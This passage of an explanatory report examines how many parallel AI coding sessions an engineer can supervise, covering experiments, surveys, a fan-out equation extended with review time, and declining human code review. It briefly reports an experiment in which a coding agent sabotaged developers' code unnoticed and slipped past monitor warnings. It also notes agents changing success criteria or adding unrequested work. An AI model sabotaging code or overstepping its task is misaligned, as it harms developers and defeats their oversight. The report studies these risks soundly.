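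Participants whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most also tended to gain most in tickets per minute, but the researchers found no such link for ratings of monitoring. This hints that planning and coordinating the work mattered more than monitoring it. The researchers treat the result as preliminary, and 16 people are too few to settle the question.

The rise in peak sessions may not mean that participants could supervise more agents, because ParallelPilot's default plan used three and they may simply have accepted it. They thought they could comfortably supervise 4.0 agents with the tool in future, compared with 2.56 without it, but nobody tested that prediction.

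Before using ParallelPilot, each person watched a five-minute video about the five practices and did a short trial. They got no equivalent lesson before the block without the tool, so some of the gain may have come from the advice rather than the tool. Eight people used ParallelPilot first, and six of them said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, for example by asking which tasks shared a file. That would have reduced the tool's measured benefit.

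The main limitation is that participants did not have to review code, manage pull requests or merge anything. The researchers checked that completed tickets matched real changes in the code but did not measure its quality. The experiment therefore shows that people got more tickets implemented, but it provides little evidence of how many changes they could have approved responsibly.

The blocks were also too short for people to forget much about a session, so switching seemed easier than it would be over a full day. On the other hand, 14 of the 16 finished all six tickets with the tool, compared with eight without it, and those who finished early had no chance to do more.

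### Noticing a problem without knowing what to do

With ParallelPilot, people were much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but they did not feel significantly more in control. Nine people saw no difference in how easy it was to verify the agents' output, four found it easier with ParallelPilot and three found it easier without it.

The interviews suggest that this is because a dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but an engineer may have to read the code to find out whether a busy agent is taking the wrong approach. One participant tended to keep going with the tool and was less likely to ask follow-up questions.

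Some of the work the tool removed had been useful. Two people said that checking each session by hand refreshed their memory of what it was doing. Another described losing this as "giving up my internal representation". Operators of the 24 self-directed search robots had similar trouble when they turned their attention to a single robot.

With only 16 people, the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement in control. But ratings for noticing rose by more than two and a half points on the seven-point scale, while ratings for success in redirecting agents rose by less than a fifth of a point.

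### Three demands on supervisors

Park and colleagues found a related concern about understanding in a much broader group of developers when they used their seven stages of supervision to analyse discussions on Reddit. They had derived the stages from watching developers work for about 40 minutes each.

The researchers started with 41,757 posts from three developer forums, made between mid-May and mid-August 2026. After an initial filter, a language model marked passages about any of the seven stages. The researchers then selected the threads with the most marked passages and analysed 102 of them, which contained 12,912 comments. They identified three demands that appear in several stages.

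Developers have to keep the agent's work in line with what they intended. An agent may change the success criteria, add work nobody requested or build on its own earlier assumptions. They also have to enforce quality, because code that works can still be repetitive and hard to maintain. Finally, they have to understand code they did not write. One developer periodically rewrote a risky function by hand "just to keep the map in my head".

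Drone operators also have to keep their machines on course, but engineers need to understand the result much more, because they may have to repair or extend the code months later. An operator can finish a mission without remembering each drone's exact path. The work of understanding the code grows with the amount the sessions produce, even if none of them interrupts the engineer.

The developers on Reddit had three main ways of coping:

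- They put more effort into planning. One reported that good plans let agents run for days without interruption, which left time to manage other agents.
- They gave some of the supervision to other agents. One developer ran separate checks for security problems, missing tests and unnecessary complexity.
- They turned repeated corrections into written rules or automatic checks. For example, one set up a script that ran the most relevant test after every edit, so that the agent learned of a mistake before building on it.

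All three can lengthen neglect time or shorten interaction time, but they also take time to set up. If an engineer spends an extra 30 minutes on a plan that prevents three five-minute interruptions, the plan has to save at least another 15 minutes elsewhere to be worthwhile.

Park and colleagues did not measure whether these strategies worked, and they call for studies that do. Their sample also favours elaborate supervision because they chose the threads with the most passages about it. Seventy of the 102 threads came from a forum for Claude Code users. The discussions are good evidence of the problems developers encounter, but not of how common each problem is.

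### How many agents people run

Running several sessions may still be unusual among developers as a whole. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a survey in which 59% of respondents used AI agents, up from 31% the year before. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely by themselves, and single-agent workflows were the norm.

Parallel use of agents is much heavier inside AI companies. In a talk hosted by OpenAI (2026), two of its economists described data on Codex use up to June. About 10% of users inside the company ran more than ten agents at once at some point in a given week. A good share of users outside the company also ran several at once, but the economists gave no exact figure.

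A weekly peak is a poor measure of how many agents someone uses in a normal hour. Someone who runs 11 agents for two minutes on Tuesday and one for the rest of the week has a peak of 11. The company figure also includes staff in departments such as legal and recruiting, who may use agents for work other than coding.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a figure closer to an average. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That is about 25 hours, roughly what three agents would work if they ran throughout the working day, or one if it ran day and night.

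The typical researcher probably had fewer, because a small group used agents far more than everyone else. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, while someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

The number of OpenAI researchers who ran four or more agents at once was also growing. But the company counted subagents, so a researcher who gave one task to an orchestrating agent with three subagents could be grouped with someone supervising four separate sessions. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

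Nicholas Arcolano, head of research at the software analytics company Jellyfish, said in a podcast interview that even highly experienced engineers tend to reach their maximum at four agents, and that extra agents only spread their attention more thinly. The interview is summarized in Tessl's *Why Developers Hit a Wall at 4 AI Agents* (2026). Jellyfish has data on 250,000 developers, but the summary gives no method for the four-agent limit, so it is unclear whether output levelled off at four agents or engineers seldom ran more.

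### Fatigue from overseeing AI

An engineer may be able to keep four sessions running for an hour but not for a whole day. The largest study of this kind of tiredness covers office work in general. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Boston Consulting Group, surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. They defined "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond what a person can handle.

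Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of people who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry". Those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* puts the rate at 18% in software engineering and development and 26% in marketing.

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'AI brain fry' is real* that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These differences are moderate, and a survey taken at one time can't show that oversight caused them. People with demanding jobs may be more likely to have AI work that needs close checking.

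The survey also asked people to rate how productive they felt on a scale from 1 to 5. Isarta's *Brain Fry* lists average scores of 3.3 with one AI tool, 3.8 with two, 4.1 with three and 3.7 with four or more. Rogelberg calls the drop after three tools a plunge, but people with four or more still felt more productive on average than those with one.

Those scores are based on the number of tools a person uses, so they don't show a limit of three coding sessions. An engineer with five Claude Code sessions is using one tool, while someone who uses a chatbot, an image generator, a meeting summarizer and an email assistant is using four, perhaps never at the same time.

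The fatigue may also be short-lived. According to Isarta, one of the researchers said it went away when people took a break, and AI use did not seem to predict more burnout.

The ParallelPilot experiment is more relevant to coding, since people reported less tracking effort and less disruptive switching with the dashboard. But 20 minutes is too short to show how tired someone would be by evening. Self-reports of switching may also be unreliable, given the earlier evidence from editor logs that developers don't always notice how often they switch. Neither study compared fatigue at different numbers of coding sessions.

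### From two sessions to a dozen

Engineers have also published accounts of their own limits. Each describes what one person could do with particular tools and tasks, and usually no one else has checked the result.

In October 2025, Olga Kundzich, a founder of the software company Moderne, thought that a developer could manage "a couple of parallel sessions at most", because developers had to plan the solution with each agent, answer its questions and examine its work (LeadDev, *The rise of coding with parallel agents*). Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents*, a lesson for engineers, recommends starting with two or three sessions and adding more only while the engineer can keep up with reviewing the work.

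In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) put his own limit at three or four sessions, depending on the work. He expected two sessions on new architectural problems to exhaust him faster than four on well-defined migrations. He attributed part of the strain to worrying about a session he had not checked for 20 minutes. He also cited Simon Willison, who described running four agents and being worn out by 11 in the morning.

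*How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* (Duthu, 2026) gives the clearest account of how the number of agents one engineer can supervise changes. Duthu is an engineer at Mergify, which sells software for merging code. In March 2026 he limited himself to two agents because each needed frequent answers, approvals and corrections. Eleven weeks later he sometimes ran a dozen sessions at once and felt less frazzled than he had with two.

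He gave two main reasons. First, agents had become more independent, and with auto mode and a clear goal he could hand over a whole task and walk away. Second, he had started using Claude Code's agent view, which showed which session was waiting. It also let him name and pin sessions, so he no longer spent hours looking for one he had opened three days earlier.

The kind of work also mattered. Over three weeks he used agents to close about 30 issues, many of them small chores that had never been urgent enough to do. It is much easier to leave an agent unattended on such chores than on a redesign.

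The dozen also includes finished sessions, which Duthu kept open until their changes had been approved, merged and deployed, in case a reviewer asked for a correction. These sessions were mostly idle, and idle sessions don't count towards fan-out, so his fan-out was probably well below 12.

He wrote that more than two sessions almost never needed him within the same five minutes. If he had ten active sessions that asked for attention at random, each every 20 minutes on average, three or more would ask in roughly half of all five-minute periods. If each asked only once an hour on average, this would happen in about one period in 20. His description therefore fits sessions that run for about an hour or more between requests, or fewer than ten active sessions.

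Duthu acknowledged that the change had put more pressure on his colleagues' reviews. He also changed his tools, tasks and way of working at about the same time, so we can't tell from his account how much each contributed.

### Why similar numbers can have different causes

Three or four coding sessions is close to the four to six robots that people managed best in the maze experiments, and to the limit of four combat drones in Dunlap's final design. These numbers could match for quite different reasons, so we can't conclude from them that people can supervise about four of anything.

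Fan-out depends on a ratio, so very different kinds of work can have the same fan-out. A robot that runs for 30 seconds and needs 10 seconds of attention has a fan-out of 4, as does a coding session that runs for 15 minutes and needs 5 minutes of attention. A better map would help a robot operator who spends those 10 seconds choosing a route, but it would do little for an engineer who spends the 5 minutes working out whether a design is sound.

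The studies also arrived at their numbers in different ways. Crandall and Cummings set the number of robots and looked for the point where results stopped improving, whereas the interviewees at Microsoft chose how many sessions to run. Three sessions may be the most they can supervise well, or it may be how many windows fit on a screen or how many independent tasks they usually have ready.

Long and colleagues set ParallelPilot's default to three agents based on their interviews, and its users then averaged a peak of 3.25 agents. If other toolmakers and teachers recommend three, more engineers will run three, whatever the real limit is.

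The vehicle results range so widely, from one or two drones to 12 missiles, that almost any number of sessions will match one of them. Duthu ran two sessions in March, in line with the results for drones with cameras, and a dozen in June, in line with those for missiles. His attention is unlikely to have improved sixfold in 11 weeks, so the cap of two was probably not a fixed mental limit. But he said that two simultaneous interruptions disrupted him as much as ever, which fits the queueing models.

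None of the 2026 studies tested whether the best number of sessions rises as agents run unattended for longer. It should if the fan-out equation describes the limit, provided that each run doesn't also take longer to review. To find out whether the same cause limits how many vehicles and how many coding sessions one person can supervise, researchers could assign engineers different numbers of sessions and vary the length of the runs.

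## Why review time limits the number of coding sessions

When a coding agent works for an hour instead of ten minutes, the engineer usually has a larger change to read. A drone operator usually has no more to do after an hour of unattended flight than after ten minutes. The original fan-out equation treats neglect time and interaction time as independent, so it leaves out the link between how long an agent works and how long its output takes to review. This is the main reason engineers can't apply the equation unchanged to coding sessions.

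Longer runs also create more review work for some vehicle operators. For example, a drone that films the ground for longer brings back more footage for someone to review. But in most of the fan-out experiments, a longer run did not leave the operator with more work at the end. In the maze experiment by Crandall and Cummings, people identified one object at a time, however far the robot had travelled to reach it.

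### Adding review to the equation

Part of each interaction takes about the same time whatever the agent has done: recalling the task, writing the next prompt, merging the result. The rest is review time, which the engineer spends judging the output before accepting it, and which grows with the amount of output. A simple way to write this is

IT = a + b × NT

where a is the fixed number of minutes per interaction, and b is the minutes of review for each minute of agent work. The fan-out equation then becomes

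FO = NT/(a + b × NT) + 1

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by NT gives

FO = 1/(a/NT + b) + 1

As runs get longer, a/NT shrinks towards zero and fan-out rises towards 1 + 1/b, but never exceeds it.

The next table uses illustrative values, with *a* set to 3 minutes. If *b* is 0.25, a ten-minute run needs 5.5 minutes of attention. The second column shows the original equation's prediction if someone measured those 5.5 minutes and assumed they would never change.

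| Length of run | Fan-out if IT stays at 5.5 minutes | Fan-out if b = 0.25 | Fan-out if b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 20 minutes | 4.6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 60 minutes | 11.9 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 240 minutes | 44.6 | 4.8 | 17 |
| Ceiling | None | 5 | 21 |

When b is 0.25, making agents run six times as long lets the engineer supervise only one or two more sessions. Going from one-hour to four-hour runs adds half a session. Reducing b to 0.05 helps far more, raising fan-out for 60-minute runs from 4.3 to 11.

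The split between a and b also affects which tools are worth having. In the 0.25 column, the fixed 3 minutes (a) make up more than half of the interaction time after a ten-minute run, but only a sixth after an hour. Dashboards and summaries mainly reduce a. They may do little to reduce b, but the ParallelPilot experiment could not test this because participants did not have to review code.

Review time is only approximately linear in run length. An agent may spend an hour finding a bug and then change one line, or spend five minutes producing 400 lines of repetitive code. Review time can also grow faster than run length, because the reviewer has to work out how more parts affect each other. If this adds 0.002 × NT² minutes, fan-out peaks at about 3.5 with runs of around 40 minutes and falls to 2.9 with two-hour runs. In that case, the engineer would do better to have the agent deliver several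 small changes than one large one.

### Faster agents, fewer sessions and more output

Suppose a new agent makes the same change in 30 minutes instead of 60. The change still takes 15 minutes to review, so b doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, and fan-out falls from 4.3 to 30/18 + 1, or 2.7. This is consistent with the earlier result that slowing a robot down raises its fan-out.

The engineer may still get more done with the faster sessions. With two of the slower sessions, each cycle takes 60 + 18 = 78 minutes, so the pair completes about 1.5 changes an hour. With two of the faster ones, each cycle takes 48 minutes, so the pair completes 2.5 changes an hour. Output rises by more than 60% even though fan-out is lower.

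The gain stops when the engineer runs out of time. Each change needs 18 minutes of attention at either speed, so nobody can complete more than 3.3 an hour. The same limit applies to lines of code. If an agent produces g lines a minute that need review, and the engineer can review r lines a minute, then b is g/r and fan-out can't exceed 1 + r/g, which falls as agents get faster. The engineer can accept at most r lines per minute of review, whatever the agents' speed.

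The amount of accepted work is therefore a better target than the number of sessions, provided the standard for accepting it stays the same. Otherwise, an engineer can easily double the amount accepted by no longer reading the changes.

### Estimating b from reading speed

Published coding and reading speeds give only a rough estimate of b. Long and colleagues write that agents produce 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. If an engineer had to read all of it, b would be between 3.5 and 10, and the ceiling on fan-out would be between 1.1 and 1.3, which rules out even a second session. Both rates come from a blog post by Blake Crosley, *Your Agent Writes Faster Than You Can Read*, which is weak evidence for such an important number.

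Long and colleagues also compare speeds in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Coding agents generate 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second, according to the 2026 paper *TraceLab*, while adults read about 5.3. The researchers calculated the reading speed from a 2019 review by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert, who estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, and counted each token as three-quarters of a word. On these figures, agents write about six to nine times as fast as people read.

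That ratio could be too high or too low as an estimate of b. Judging whether code is correct takes longer than reading the same number of words in a history book. But agents also spend time running tests, and the engineer mainly has to read the final diff, which leaves out much of what agents write, such as messages, searches and edits that they later replace.

Suppose an agent runs for an hour and produces a 300-line change. At 30 lines a minute, the engineer takes 10 minutes to read it, so b is 0.17 and the ceiling is 7. If the change handles payments and the engineer checks it at 5 lines a minute, review takes an hour, so b is 1 and the ceiling is 2. The same engineer using the same agent can therefore have very different limits on the same day.

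An engineer can estimate b by timing reviews after runs of different lengths. If ten-minute runs take 5.5 minutes of attention on average and one-hour runs take 18, the extra 50 minutes of agent work added 12.5 minutes of review, so b is 0.25. The runs need to involve similar work, and the measured time should include testing the result by hand.

### Bugs in larger changes

An engineer may find that long runs take hardly any longer to review than short ones. This could mean that b is very low, or that the engineer is missing more.

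*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people reviewed larger changes less effectively and a smaller share of their comments were useful. Reviewers also had more difficulty with changes that mixed several purposes and with bugs they could recognize only by looking at code outside the change.

The researchers found much the same pattern when AI agents reviewed the changes. An agent's odds of catching a bug fell by about 40% for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the change's size. An agent that caught 70% of the bugs at one size would catch about 58% in changes one standard deviation larger. Changes that mixed code, tests and configuration files were harder for agents too, even after the researchers adjusted for size.

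This is another reason to make changes smaller, but splitting them only helps up to a point. Each extra pull request adds a fixed amount of time, and a bug that depends on two parts of the program is no easier to see when the parts are in separate pull requests.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a software company where code arrived faster than people could review it. The data covered January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

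Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Most of the extra work went to automated review or got a human approval without comment:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
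|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this pattern if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the other pull requests quickly. These counts don't prove that people read less of each change, though, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

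The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, a merged change did not rise. The ratio of bug fixes to new features was also no higher after AI-written changes than after other changes. This is the best evidence that the ceiling is not rigid, because the company reduced the human review each change received and no sudden rise in failures followed.

Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, service failures and maintenance problems. Counting reverts in the first month, for example, misses faults that nobody notices until later.

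The study measured elapsed time rather than minutes of attention, so it can't supply a value for b. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month, but they may have been waiting for most of that time. The study also can't show how many sessions anyone ran at once, because the logs recorded only which tools people used and how much they spent on them.

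AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The company also gave its engineers unlimited use of the tools, so conditions there were more favourable than at most workplaces.

### Work passed on to colleagues

Fan-out counts only one person's time, but a pull request usually takes a colleague's time as well. Suppose each one-hour run needs 3 fixed minutes, 6 minutes of the author's review and 9 minutes of a colleague's. If we count only the author's time, fan-out is 60/9 + 1, or 7.7. If everyone on the team works this way, each engineer also spends 9 minutes reviewing a colleague's work for each run of their own, and fan-out drops to 60/18 + 1, or 4.3. An engineer with seven sessions can therefore feel comfortable while the team's queue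 of unreviewed changes keeps growing.

Records from public projects suggest that some of this review never gets done. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures how many pull requests in AI projects on GitHub had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate stayed near 80% for pull requests without traceable AI use and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use. The gap disappears when the paper weights results by contributor, which suggests that it depends heavily on which people use AI most.

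For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. The name suggests people who run many agents, so this may be the most relevant figure for parallel sessions. But the group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can explain at most part of its low rate.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) also finds that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Developers with little history in a project got faster approval and less scrutiny for such work than its core members. This is worrying because these newer developers are probably the least able to judge how an agent's change affects the rest of the program. The missing reviews may overstate the problem, since authors can check their own work without leaving a record on GitHub.

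### More code than releases

Other evidence suggests that people remain a bottleneck after the code is written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. For someone who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone, the combined increases were:

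- about 17 times as many lines of code
- 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes
- about 150% more pull requests
- 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can use.

In their model of software production, AI output has no value until a person reviews it, and the review effort per unit plays the same role as b. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with more human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the elasticity were zero, extra code would be worthless without extra human effort.

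Their model has a ceiling too. Suppose AI could produce unlimited output at one stage while human effort at the next stage stayed the same. With an elasticity of 0.25, output at the next stage could grow by a factor of at most

(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage by which that stage's output rises when it receives 1% more input from the previous stage. If θ is 0.5, an illustrative value, the limit is 1.26, so unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

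Much of the gap between 180% and 30%, though, arises after the pull request, when teams decide what to ship and when. A release can also contain more changes than it used to. The gap therefore doesn't measure review. The study is evidence for a human limit somewhere between writing code and shipping it, but it breaks down results by type of agent, not by how many agents someone runs at once.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. If the other 12% took no human time and each change in the 88% took as long as before, the same people could complete only about 14% more changes.

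But steering can mean writing one sentence or working for an afternoon, and someone may still have reviewed the 12%. The figure is therefore weak evidence about b, and it doesn't distinguish people with one session from people with five. An AI company could steer a high share of its changes and still produce much more if each change needed less steering than before.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. An engineer who used to read code for an hour a day would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much at the same speed. Unless they used to spend very little time on review, Anthropic's engineers must now read a smaller share of the code, read it faster or leave more of the checking to software.

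### How much automated checks can reduce review

The obvious way to ease the limit set by review time is to let software do the checking, and programming is well suited to this. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that software can check an agent's code automatically and that errors show up quickly, whereas a legal document needs a qualified person's judgement.

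Tests reduce review time most when they cover what could go wrong, as they can when an agent only replaces an outdated function name. They reduce it much less for a new feature, because someone first has to decide what the correct behaviour is.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification in every case, while a test checks only particular cases. The engineer can then review the specification instead of the code, which saves time if the specification is much shorter. But a program proven never to let an account balance drop below zero can still charge the wrong customer if the specification doesn't include a rule for which customer to charge.

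There is better data on agents that review code. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in 98 established open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge. The other half had got past the reviewers and any tests the projects ran, and people found them later. The researchers gave each agent the original change without saying it contained a bug, and counted the bug as caught if it appeared among the agent's top five comments.

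The best agent caught 71.9% of the bugs. It found 79.6% of those that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A model from five months earlier caught 47.7% overall. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes, during which the engineer can do something else.

An engineer who relied entirely on this agent would therefore miss about one in five of the bugs a human reviewer would have caught, but catch about two in three of those the reviewer would have missed. The agent alone would catch more bugs than the human alone. Together they would have caught 82.1%, only about ten percentage points more than the agent alone.

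Those totals depend on how the researchers built the benchmark. Human reviewers scored 50% because half of the bugs chosen for it were ones they had caught. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, and it doesn't count false alarms. A real team's figures could be quite different.

When the researchers repeated the test on two large private codebases at one company, the kind of code many engineers work on, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in those codebases were visible in the change itself, compared with 46% in the public projects. The agents ran code in fewer than one in ten of their steps, and they sometimes relied on a misleading description of the change. They were better than people at finding severe bugs but worse at finding code that would be hard to maintain.

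Automated reviews also take time to read. The best agent wrote about 1,100 to 1,300 words per review, which takes around five minutes to read at normal speed. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but did not save them time or increase the number of serious problems they found. That study may understate what current agents can do, but it shows that an automated review doesn't necessarily reduce b if the engineer still reads everything.

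A correct warning helps only if someone acts on it. Long and colleagues cite an experiment, *Coding with "Enemy"* (2026), in which 94% of more than 100 developers did not notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their program. When a monitoring system gave an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they had not thought much about the warning.

The large reductions in review time come from not reading some changes at all. If an engineer reads one change in five and leaves the rest to automated checks, b falls from 0.25 to 0.05. This is reasonable if the unread changes are small, visible in one place and easy to undo. Yang and colleagues recommend matching the amount of review to the complexity of the change, and He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. That way, the decision isn't left to engineers when they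 are busy.

### When nobody understands the code

Engineers find bugs through review, but they also learn what is in the program, and a reviewing agent can't do that learning for them.

The software researcher Margaret Storey uses "cognitive debt" for the gap between how a system has developed and what its team understands about it. The more familiar term, technical debt, refers to shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. In *cognitive debt*, Storey (2026) points out that an agent may write readable code and still leave the people responsible for it lost. She reports in *cognitive debt revisited* that several programmers, including Simon Willison, described getting lost in their own projects.

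This lost understanding can later raise both a and b. Suppose an engineer starts skimming changes, so b falls to 0.05 and fan-out with one-hour runs rises to 11. Months later, the engineer has to begin every review by spending ten minutes working out how the surrounding code behaves. This raises the fixed time from 3 minutes to 13 and lowers fan-out to 60/16 + 1, or 4.8, barely more than the 4.3 of someone who had read everything carefully. These figures are invented, but they show how skimming can seem to work very well until someone has to change the code.

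Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi, makes a related argument, quoted in Willison (2026). People also make mistakes, but they write slowly, which limits how many mistakes can enter a program in a day. A group of agents has no such limit, and small errors can build up before anyone notices. Slow human review limits the number of sessions, but it also limits how quickly errors accumulate.

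Evidence of long-term harm is still mixed. He et al. cite one study in which AI weakened developers' understanding of their code and their sense of ownership over it. They also cite a controlled experiment that found no maintenance penalty when new developers extended code others had written with AI help. However, the original developers in that experiment had worked on the code alongside an AI rather than merging the output of several sessions unread.

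The harm from not understanding a change probably depends on how much other code relies on it. If nobody understands a prototype's charting code, the team can throw it away and ask for another version, but when that code stores customer accounts, every later session that uses those accounts becomes harder to review. An engineer who can't read everything should therefore read the shared code first, even when the tests pass and the reviewing agent has found nothing wrong.
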